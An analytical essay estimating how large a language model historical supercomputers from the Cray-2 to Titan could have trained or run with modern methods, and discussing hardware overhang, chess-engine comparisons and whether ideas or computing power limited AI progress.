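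The base case is a 90-day training run at 20% of a machine's Linpack speed. For the machines below, that is 13–15% of rated speed, a more conservative assumption than MIT FutureTech's 25%. For BlueGene/L, 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.2 × 7.8 million seconds gives 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives 1.9 billion parameters, which need 38 billion training tokens.

| | Cray-2 (1985) | ASCI Red (1997) | BlueGene/L (2005) | Titan (2012) |
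|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Parameters | 4.3 million | 132 million | 1.9 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 85 million | 2.6 billion | 38 billion | 300 billion |
| Memory for parameters and Adam | 140 MB | 2.1 GB | 31 GB | 240 GB |
| Loss | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Perplexity | 170 | 27 | 11 | 8 |

The losses for the last three machines come from Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, which describes 2022 methods. That formula fails for a network as small as the Cray-2's, so that machine's loss comes from the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers.

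All four models would fit in their machines' memory. The Cray-2's model would take up 7% of its 2 GB, even with 64-bit numbers. On the other machines, no single node could hold a model, so several nodes would have to share each copy. ASCI Red had about 130 MB per node, and 32 nodes could share a copy at 66 MB each. On BlueGene/L, splitting a copy across 64 nodes would fill 480 MB of each node's 512 MB and leave almost no room for activations, so engineers would have to use groups of 128. Titan's graphics cards had 6 GB each, and 64 of them could hold a copy.

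Text is no obstacle either, since the Canadian Hansard would have been enough for the Cray-2 and the web for the other three.

Dwyer (2026) objects in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* that researchers derived scaling laws on expensive hardware and have not tested them enough on small computing budgets. The objection is fair for the Cray-2 and, to a lesser extent, ASCI Red, but the models for BlueGene/L and Titan are within the range of sizes and text lengths that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

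The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. Karpathy's program nanochat uses 10.5 as its best ratio, counting only some of the parameters. At that ratio, BlueGene/L's compute budget would suit a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens. This model should perform about as well as the one based on a ratio of 20, because the loss changes little around the best ratio.

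### How utilisation and running time change the answer

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation, but people have measured it on some real neural networks. Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards (2019), in *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, describe Bunyip, a cluster their university built in about 2000 from 98 ordinary PCs with two Pentium III processors each. They used it to train a network of 1.73 million parameters to recognise printed Japanese characters. In a four-hour test, Bunyip sustained 1.63 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 38% of the rated speed of its chips.

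*Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019) reports almost the same share, about 38% of rated 16-bit speed, on 27,510 graphics chips of the Summit supercomputer. Both cases were easier than training a large language model. The Summit program trained many separate networks, which hardly need to exchange data. Bunyip's processors worked for several minutes before combining their gradients, whereas a language model needs thousands of updates, and its layers may have to span several nodes.

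A careless program could run much more slowly. The Bunyip team wrote its own routine for multiplying matrices, which kept numbers in the processor's fastest memory for as long as possible. On large matrices it ran up to 29 times as fast as a plain version. A range of 5% to 40% therefore seems reasonable for a team with a few months to write its software. The table gives the number of parameters for each case.

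| | Cray-2 | ASCI Red | BlueGene/L | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days at 5% | 2.1 million | 66 million | 0.95 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 90 days at 20% | 4.3 million | 132 million | 1.9 billion | 15 billion |
| 90 days at 40% | 6.0 million | 186 million | 2.7 billion | 21 billion |
| One year at 20% | 8.6 million | 265 million | 3.8 billion | 30 billion |
| One year at 40% | 12 million | 375 million | 5.4 billion | 43 billion |

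Model size grows only with the square root of compute, so an eightfold error in utilisation changes it by a factor of 2.8. For BlueGene/L, the best row has 32 times the compute of the worst, and the loss falls from 2.54 to 2.21. Most of the uncertainty about what these machines could have done is therefore about how much better today's methods are than those of 2022, and about what a model with a given loss can do, rather than about utilisation.

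Titan is the hardest of the four to judge. Its cards did 32-bit arithmetic three times as fast as the 64-bit arithmetic used in the Linpack test, so 20% of the Linpack speed is only about 5% of their top 32-bit speed. But *FireCaffe* (2015) describes training image networks on only 32 to 128 of Titan's roughly 18,000 cards, so how well one network would have trained on all of them is a guess.

### A hundred PCs in 2000

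Bunyip cost only $150,913, including three weeks of labour. At its measured speed, it could have performed 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP in 90 days, more than half of ASCI Red's base case. That amount of computation suits a language model of about 100 million parameters.

Training such a model with Adam takes 1.6 GB of memory, and each PC had 384 MB. With pipeline parallelism, eight PCs could hold one copy at about 200 MB each, for 12 copies in all. The links were slow, at 100 million bits per second, but they would be fast enough because each group of eight PCs would process only about 22 tokens a second and pass on a few kilobytes per token. If each update covered 500,000 tokens in passages of 512, the PCs would spend about 8% of the time waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty.

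A university department could therefore have trained a model of this size in 2000. The Bunyip team's longest run, on the Japanese characters, took 57 hours and used 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP, 14 times the compute in the Cray-2's base case.

### Could BlueGene/L have trained GPT-2 in 41 days?

The claim that BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days depends partly on an estimate of GPT-2's training compute, which OpenAI never published. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the two usual ways to estimate such a figure. One is to count the operations from the model's design and training text, and the other is to multiply the hardware's speed by the training time. The first is uncertain for GPT-2 because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times the model went through its text, and the second because the reports of its hardware are unofficial.

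The highest of the four estimates that dynomight collected is 13 times the lowest. The lowest, 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, uses the 6ND rule and assumes a single pass through the text. The second, 8 × 10^20, is based on an unsourced report that training took two days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. DeepMind's Gopher project used 2.5 × 10^21 for a model of the same size, but trained it on 14 times as much text, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The fourth, from a published survey, is also 2.5 × 10^21, but dynomight could not work out how the figure was calculated. He settled on 10^21.

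The second number is the speed, for which the claim takes BlueGene/L's full Linpack result. The table shows the effect of both numbers.

| GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | Days at full Linpack speed | Days at 20% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^20 | 8 | 39 |
| 8 × 10^20 | 33 | 165 |
| 10^21 | 41 | 206 |
| 2.5 × 10^21 | 103 | 516 |

With dynomight's figure for GPT-2 and a realistic speed, the run takes about seven months, roughly five times as long as dynomight claimed. The main point still holds. BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 within a year on all but the highest estimate, and on that one a well-written program running at 40% of peak speed would have finished in about eight and a half months.

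### Repeating the calculation with a 2026 recipe

Earlier machines could have trained a GPT-2-grade model with more efficient methods than OpenAI used in 2019. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives an exact compute count of 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for its January 2026 model, which was trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. That is 1/23 of dynomight's compute figure for the original GPT-2, and BlueGene/L would have needed nine days at 20% utilization.

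IBM had a smaller BlueGene at its research centre in New York State. In November 2005 TOP500 ranked it second in the world, at 9.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It could have trained the 2026 model in 27 days.

The earliest machine that could have finished training within a year is probably ASCI White, which IBM built for the weapons laboratory that later housed BlueGene/L. Parallel.ru's copy of the November 2000 ranking lists its Linpack speed as 4.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

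| Machine | Year | Time at 20% of Linpack speed |
|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 5.1 years |
| ASCI Red after its upgrade | 1999 | 2.9 years |
| ASCI White | 2000 | 1.4 years |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 70 days |
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | 9 days |

ASCI White misses the time limit in the base case, but it would have finished in time at 28% of its Linpack speed. That is a modest target, because its Linpack result was only 40% of its rated speed. The Earth Simulator would have finished well within the limit. The original GPT-2, at 10^21 FLOP, could not have been trained in time until BlueGene/L in 2005. A 23-fold saving in compute thus makes the date only three to five years earlier, because the fastest supercomputers were improving so quickly.

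To train the 2026 model in a year, a laboratory would have needed a sustained 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about eight and a half times Bunyip's speed. At Bunyip's prices, enough PCs to reach that speed would have cost about $1.3 million in 2000. The actual cost would have been higher because each PC would have needed more memory, and the pipelines would have spent more time idle with more than 800 PCs sharing each update.

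Later entries on the leaderboard appear to need even less computation. By March 2026 the recipe needed 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 12, which implies about 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP. However, much of that gain came with a switch to ClimbMix, an NVIDIA collection whose sources include text written by language models. The January model is the fairer comparison because it was trained on FineWeb-Edu, which consists of pages written by people and selected by a filter that human graders could have trained.

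A laboratory that could do only one training run might also have missed the target by chance. Karpathy ran one of the March recipes seven times with identical settings, and three of the models scored below GPT-2. Small random differences between runs caused this, so a careful laboratory would have trained for somewhat longer than the minimum.

The recipe's value embeddings, described in nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, suit old supercomputers particularly well. They are tables that the model looks up for each token, and they add about 150 million parameters but almost no arithmetic. BlueGene/L had far more memory than a model of this size could fill, so its programmers could have used much larger tables, though nobody has measured how much that would help.

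### What a model can do at each budget

A Cray-2 could have delivered a little over 10^15 FLOP. A Transformer trained with that much compute would have a loss of 5.1, or about 1.76 bits per character, assuming 4.2 characters per token. IBM's 1992 trigram model reached 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, and IBM's model was built from ten times as much text. Still, it suggests that a Transformer trained on a Cray-2 would have predicted general English about as well as a large table of word counts. The Transformer could have produced plausible short phrases but hardly a coherent paragraph.

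Small networks do much better with very simple language, such as short children's stories. But developers usually use far more than 10^15 FLOP to train these story models, and larger models generate the training text.

At 10^18 FLOP the results become recognisable as modern language modelling. The NanoGPT speedrun's January 2025 record matched the smallest GPT-2 using 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which ASCI Red could have performed in 23 days. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports a later record of 2 minutes 20 seconds, or about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A model of this kind writes grammatical sentences and stays on a subject for a while, but it contradicts itself, invents facts and can't reliably follow an instruction.

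*Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research, sets a similar task with a smaller budget. The network may have at most 50.3 million parameters and must reach 1.05 bits per byte, using a fixed pool of 631 million tokens. At the allowed 239 million FLOP per token, one pass through the pool takes 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2022 formula predicts about 1.4 bits per character for that much compute. Easier text explains part of the difference, but the result supports the view that 2026 methods would have beaten the losses in the base-case table.

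METR (2026) counts 77 speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, not including failed attempts. Even if every record run had used as little compute as the one from January 2025, repeating all 77 on ASCI Red would have taken almost five years. A laboratory in 1997 could therefore have got good results quickly only if the visitor from 2026 had brought the exact settings.

The table gives ordinary test scores for larger training budgets. The first column shows the 560-million-parameter model that nanochat originally offered. The second shows a larger model from the same project, with scores from *nanochat-d24* (2026). By the 6ND rule, training this larger model took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or two-thirds of BlueGene/L's base case.

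| Test | About 4 × 10^19 FLOP | About 3 × 10^20 FLOP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 38.8% | about 70% | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 31.5% | about 40% | 25% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 4.6% | about 20% | 0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 8.5% | – | 0% |

The project's documentation compares a model trained with 4 × 10^19 FLOP to a ["kindergartener"]. That model can hold a simple conversation, write a poem and answer some questions about the world, often wrongly. The model trained with 3 × 10^20 FLOP has learned a good deal of school science but still fails most arithmetic problems.

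Both models had help that a laboratory in 2005 would have lacked. After the initial training, they learned to chat partly from conversations written by larger models, and they practised on questions like those in the tests. Before this later stage, a 1.38-billion-parameter model described in *nanochat-d24* scored no better than guessing on MMLU and ARC-Easy. Afterwards, it scored 35.3% on MMLU and 52.6% on ARC-Easy. People could have written the example conversations instead, though probably fewer of them.

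BlueGene/L could have delivered 10^21 FLOP in seven months, enough for a laboratory to somewhat exceed these scores. OpenAI used about that much compute to train the original GPT-2 with the methods of 2019. The model could continue a news story convincingly for several paragraphs, and it scored 50.8% on ARC-Easy.

Models that learn from larger models do far better for their size, so their results don't show what an old computer could have achieved without a larger model to learn from. Microsoft's phi-1 of 2023 has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, almost exactly the compute in BlueGene/L's base case. It solved about half of the HumanEval problems, six times the share in the table. Its training text included programming textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 helped select the rest. In 2024 Karpathy, quoted by Willison, called this process a ["staircase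 of improvement"], in which each model helps write the training text for the next. A laboratory in 2005 had no larger model to start from, but if a visitor had brought the finished text along with the methods, BlueGene/L could have trained a model like phi-1 in three months.

### GPT-3 and the models of today

According to Jones, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, which is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Today's frontier models need at least 10^26 FLOP. The table in *Compute-intensive models* lists 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025, estimated from its training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. The times below again assume that each machine trains at 20% of its Linpack speed.

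| Model | Cray-2 | ASCI Red | BlueGene/L | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-grade, 2026 recipe | 4,900 years | 5.1 years | 9 days | 3.4 hours |
| GPT-2, original | 110,000 years | 118 years | 206 days | 3.3 days |
| GPT-3 | 36 million years | 37,000 years | 180 years | 2.8 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11 billion years | 12 million years | 56,000 years | 900 years |

GPT-3 itself was out of reach in 2005 and just about possible in 2012. A model as good as GPT-3 would have needed less computation, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size. By the refitted scaling formula, a model with 40 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken Titan 1.7 years. Other improvements since 2020 would have to cut the computation by another factor of seven to bring the run down to 90 days. The total saving would then be about 12-fold,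 near the low end of the 10- to 50-fold saving over 2019 methods that seems plausible for large runs. Titan could perhaps have trained a model of GPT-3's quality in three months, provided it reached 20% with a network that large.

No comparable adjustment would make the frontier model practical to train. Even if future methods cut its 10^26 FLOP by a factor of a thousand, training would take 56 years on BlueGene/L and about 11 months on Titan.

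### What reasoning training and long answers would add

The later training that teaches a model to reason adds surprisingly little arithmetic at this scale. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) gives the cost of one step of reinforcement learning as

C ≈ 2 × N × (tokens written) + 6 × N × (tokens trained on)

If the model trains on everything it writes, each token takes 8N FLOP, compared with 6N in ordinary training. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also gives 8N, but its count leaves out generating the text and includes a pass through a reference copy of the model, which is used to keep the new version from drifting too far. It gives 14N for an older method that uses a second network to score the answers.

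Suppose BlueGene/L's 1.9-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, writing 500 tokens per attempt. At 8N FLOP per token, this would take 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about six hours in the base case. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, the run would take five days. Generating text is harder to do efficiently than ordinary training, because the model can produce each token only after the previous one. But the machine could work on thousands of attempts at once, so the real time might be a few times longer, but not hundreds of times.

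Reinforcement learning would have helped modestly. It raised the smaller nanochat model's score on GSM8K from 4.6% to 7.6%, and the 1.38-billion-parameter model's from 10.2% to 16.5%. The larger model solved none of the problems before it had seen example answers, so reinforcement learning alone would have had no correct answers to reinforce. A model trained on BlueGene/L could have gained a little from reinforcement learning, but one trained on the Cray-2 almost certainly could not have.

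The larger machines could have generated long answers in a reasonable time. A group of 128 BlueGene/L nodes, enough to hold one copy of the model, could have generated about 29 tokens per second, or a 10,000-token answer in about six minutes. The whole machine could have generated 512 such answers at once.

### Running a finished model on an old machine

These laboratories would have faced much looser limits in running a finished modern model than in training one, partly because running a model needs no memory for gradients or Adam's averages.

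Running a model of N parameters takes 2N FLOP per token, so a machine that sustains S FLOP per second can run a model of S/2 parameters at one token per second, if the model fits in memory. In 90 days, the same machine can train a model of about 255 × √S parameters. The model it can run is larger than the one it can train by a factor of √S/510, which grows as machines get faster. The factor is about 33 for the Cray-2 in the base case and nearly 15,000 for BlueGene/L. The table pairs three machines with models that fit in their memory.

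| Machine | Finished model | Running speed | Time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-2 (1985) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | one token every 11 seconds | 110,000 years |
| ASCI Red (1997) | gpt-oss-20b, 21 billion parameters | 37 tokens per second | about 37,000 years |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 160 tokens per second | 180 years |

GPT-2 would fit in the Cray-2's memory only with its parameters stored in 8-bit form, and unpacking them would slow the model down further. A 100-token reply would take at least 18 minutes.

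ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, could have run OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at a speed that users would find acceptable today. The model took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. With 32-bit numbers its parameters take up 84 GB, a seventh of ASCI Red's memory, and because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token.

The running speeds are totals for the whole machine. A single conversation would run more slowly because the nodes would have to exchange results after every layer for each new token, and even small messages take time. Serving many users at once would make up for most of the delay, since some nodes could work on one conversation while others waited for the next token of another.

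## Hardware overhang: whether it existed and why nobody used it

Nobody in 1997 could have run gpt-oss-20b without being given the trained model from the future. By 2005, however, the fastest computer could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 from scratch. AI forecasters call it a hardware overhang when existing computers could support much stronger AI than anyone yet knows how to build. One way to measure an overhang is to count the years from when a machine could first have trained a given model in under a year to when somebody trained it.

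| Model | Machine | Trained in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, 2026 methods | ASCI Red, 1997 | 2019 | 22 years |
| Largest GPT-2, 2026 methods | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 2019 | 17 years |
| Largest GPT-2, original methods | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 2019 | 14 years |
| GPT-3 quality, 2026 methods | Titan, 2012 | 2020 | perhaps 8 years |

An earlier machine might also have completed some of these runs, so the true gaps could be longer. The gaps are shorter for the larger model because developers raised their spending quickly. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment in computing for machine learning has grown by a factor of 4.3 a year since 2012, while the speed of the leading supercomputers had long grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. In 1985 there was hardly any overhang for language, because a Transformer trained on a Cray-2 would have done only about as well as a table of word counts.

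### Unspent money

A developer has a spending overhang when it knows the method but has spent little on it, so it can get a much stronger model by paying for more computing. Two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) argued that the whole industry was in this position. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could have paid $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger, and Jones expected projects on that scale within months.

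Jones also considered physical obstacles. Training GPT-3 took about 500 chip-years, and 500 chips were about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales. If several companies had each ordered a hundred times as many, they could have exhausted the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips for one job was also much harder than connecting 500.

Jones was right that the money was available but wrong about how soon companies would spend it. Five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that no rival had trained a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size. After nine months Jones conceded that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla, published in 2022, used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-3. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 1,500 times as much as GPT-3.

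Gwern's explanation was that Google's laboratories had the chips, money and staff but did not believe that a simple network would keep improving as it grew, so the limiting factor was "less hardware than human". This is relevant to the older cases because it shows that capable organisations can leave computing power unused even after somebody has published a method that works.

### Chess programs on old computers

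Hardware overhang can be measured more directly in chess, because player ratings give a common scale across decades. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 general processors and 480 chips built for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how well a modern chess program would have played on an ordinary computer of that period.

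The program was Stockfish 8, which chooses a move by searching ahead through many positions. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could search, and rated the slowed versions from 10,000 matches against one another and against older programs. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 PC from 1994 could run about 70 million. With modern software, a desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its largest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

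A year later Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish's measured speeds on old PCs. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997, but the post's figures point to an earlier year. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that Hippke used for calibration. With almost exactly that many positions, Stockfish had a rating of 2,977, well above Kasparov's.

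The programs people had in the 1990s were much weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year the best program on a Swedish rating list passed the best human, with 2,902 points against Kasparov's 2,851. The overhang on personal computers was therefore about nine to twelve years, somewhat shorter than the gap for GPT-2.

Hippke also ran the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, while a good desktop processor had become only eight times as fast. Hippke attributes 50–70% of the improvement in those years to better software. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold at tournament speed. Gwern cites similar evidence from programs that solve logical puzzles. In a 2020 study by Fichte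 and colleagues, new software on old hardware beat old software on new hardware.

Chess is only a loose analogy for language models. Stockfish 8 needs no training, so Hippke measured only the compute needed to run a program, and running a language model takes much less compute than training it. Stockfish's developers also tested their changes by playing thousands of very fast games on modern computers. A team in 1994 could have run the finished program, but would have needed far longer to find the same improvements.

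The overhang also shrinks on very slow machines. Halving Stockfish's computing lowered its rating by only 14 points at the fastest setting, but by 335 at the slowest. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach the same level on a 200 MHz Pentium.

Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He chose chess because it has a long history and consistent ratings. One reader replied that a long history implies unusually slow progress, so chess may be a poor guide to the rest of AI.

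### Missing ideas or missing computers

The simplest explanation for the unused capacity is that nobody knew how to use it. The methods missing in 2005, such as the Transformer and Adam, may not have been essential. A recurrent network with modern layers needs only about twice as much compute as a Transformer at 10^18 FLOP, and Gwern thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked at larger scales too, though less efficiently. If so, the most important missing idea was that a simple network becomes useful when it learns to predict enough text. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, has said the missing piece was "conviction".

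MIT FutureTech replies that ideas depend on hardware. If researchers had more computing power, it argues, good results would have shown them earlier which directions were promising and would have attracted more people and investment. It cites Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small.

Evidence from other fields gives this view some support. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power. These shares are hard to estimate because methods and machines improved over the same years.

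Much earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) made a similar case in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he argued that AI improves as fast as its researchers get faster machines. For example, good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 million instructions per second. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers passed 100 million.

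Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had chosen fields that many AI researchers avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge people could put into a program. Language models later made this distinction less important because they get their knowledge from text, so anyone with enough text can make up for a shortage of knowledge with more computing.

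If MIT FutureTech is right, old computers should have been too slow for the research that produced modern methods, even where they were fast enough for the final training run. We can check this against published figures for how much computing that research used.

### The computing needed to discover the Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a system for translation. The base model took 12 hours to train on one machine with eight P100 graphics chips, using an estimated 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The big model took 3.5 days on the same machine and used an estimated 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

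These figures are probably too high. At their full rated speed, the eight chips could have performed only about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP in 12 hours, so the base model's figure would require 90% utilisation. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) gives the base model's size as 65 million parameters. The model trained on about 5 billion tokens, counting both languages, so the 6ND rule gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

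In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute for every model that Vaswani and colleagues trained for their paper and got 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Barnett did the same for 35 other methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how long some of these experiments would have taken at 20% of each old machine's Linpack speed.

| Method | Published experiments (FLOP) | ASCI Red (1997) | BlueGene/L (2005) |
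|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a tokenizer | 9.0 × 10^18 | 1.1 years | 2 days |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.1 years | 4 days |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 4.7 years | 8 days |
| Rotary encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 | 11 years | 20 days |
| RMSNorm, a form of normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 16 years | 28 days |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12,000 years | 59 years |

BlueGene/L, the largest computer of 2005, could have run the experiments for the first five methods in about two months, while ASCI Red, the largest of 1997, would have needed 35 years. Researchers working the way they did in the 2010s could therefore have discovered most parts of a small modern Transformer on BlueGene/L, but not on ASCI Red.

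The total compute was higher, because papers leave out failed attempts and the earlier research they build on. Vaswani and colleagues credit one co-author with having tried "countless model variants". If the work behind the Transformer took ten times the published compute, it would have occupied BlueGene/L for about three months, or for more than two years if it took a hundred times as much.

On the other hand, researchers short of computing power could have managed with less. Barnett points out that they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. Pearce and Song, for example, later recovered the Chinchilla rule's growth rate with very small models, although they already knew what result to look for. Each of their runs used at most about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, which would have taken about 17 hours on ASCI Red.

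Small experiments would also have made the Transformer look less impressive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 training budgets, but the advantage shrinks in smaller runs. In a month, a 200 MHz PC from 1997 could have performed about 10^14 FLOP. Extending their fitted curves to that budget gives the Transformer a loss only about 4% lower than the LSTM's. A researcher could easily have attributed this difference to better tuning. On a workstation from 1989, the Transformer would probably have done worse than the LSTM.

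A researcher with a single processor would also have gained little from how well the Transformer runs on parallel chips. MIT FutureTech's argument is therefore strong when applied to people with ordinary computers, who could hardly have recognised the best method even if somebody had suggested it. It is weaker for anyone with months of time on BlueGene/L.

### Who controlled the large machines

Moravec predicted that nobody would use the largest computers for AI. He estimated that the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the human brain's power, but saw no reason for their owners to use a rare $20 million machine to imitate one person. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote. By affordable he meant about $1,000, a price he expected the power to reach in the 2020s.

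Hanson asked whether AI researchers could have moved faster by pooling their money. Moravec replied that all the money they had received over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. Most supercomputers were at nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Moravec added that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had taught generations of students that AI did not need so much computing.

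A few AI groups got Connection Machines, parallel computers with thousands of small processors, but found them hard to use. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways to fit a robot mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second, compared with 20 million on the workstation on his desk.

Moravec also calculated the effect of giving all the computing to a few researchers. In his model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have computers fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each would have them in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and a smaller group has fewer chances to get lucky.

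Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, thought Moravec's $1,000 threshold was too low. A computer that does the work of someone paid $50 an hour for three years is worth about $1 million, so Grace expected somebody to build such a system about a decade before Moravec's date. AlexNet, which ran on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each, fits Moravec's picture of cheap hardware. GPT-3, which used $5 million of computing, is closer to Grace's picture, though neither was the human-level system Moravec and Grace had in mind.

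Lack of access explains fairly well why nobody used the hardware this way in 1997, but it is less convincing for later years. In 2000 a university's inexpensive Bunyip cluster could have trained the base Transformer in under eight months. By the mid-2000s IBM had its own smaller BlueGene, and Google was training its huge n-gram models. Both companies had the computers, the staff and a use for better language models, but they lacked good evidence that a large neural network would be worth months on an expensive machine.

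### A feedback loop between results and investment

dynomight explains how such evidence eventually built up. Cheaper computing allowed people to try more demanding models, and promising results brought in more researchers. They had new ideas, which led to better results and attracted more money. Cheaper hardware therefore sped up the whole process as well as lowering the cost of each run.

ELMo, a recurrent text model from 2018, trained for two weeks on three gaming graphics cards, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. The smaller version of BERT took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and GPT-2 took a week on 32 newer TPUs. Each team could cite earlier results to justify the cost.

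dynomight contrasts this with the American programme to land on the moon. In 1961 engineers understood the physics well enough to plan the whole project and justify a huge investment. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the models would be. A manager who refused to give a language project 200 days on BlueGene/L in 2005 would have made a reasonable decision.

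On this account, the most valuable information about a new AI system is that it works. dynomight imagines people rebuilding the computers of 2005 after civilisation collapses, remembering only that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model that generates useful text. He thinks they would probably build one without waiting for the computers of 2018. He therefore doubts that AI companies make the world much safer by keeping technical details secret while showing off their results, because each public demonstration leads everyone else to invest more. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made a similar point about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

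The slow response to GPT-3 shows that a demonstration isn't always enough, because the people who control budgets also have to believe that the results will continue. OpenAI had published impressive results and described its general method, but rivals with much larger budgets still took years to go far beyond it.

The explanation depends on the date. In 1985 hardware was clearly the limit. In 1997 the fastest computer could have trained a small GPT-2, but its owners needed it for nuclear weapons work, and it was too slow for the research that led to the method. By 2005 a few organisations had enough computing power for both the research and the training, so missing ideas and low confidence mattered more. MIT FutureTech's claim that hardware efficiency was the binding limit for seventy years holds for today's frontier models, but it is too strong for a model like GPT-2.

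### How suddenly progress could come

An overhang could make progress sudden, because whoever finds the missing method can use it at once on computers that already exist. If someone had found the right methods in 2005, the best text generators could have gone from n-gram models to GPT-2's level in a single training run. The result could also have spread quickly, because running a model takes much less computation than training it. At 20% of its Linpack speed, BlueGene/L could have generated about 15,000 tokens per second with the 1.9-billion-parameter model it could train in 90 days, enough for 1,500 simultaneous conversations at ten tokens per second each.

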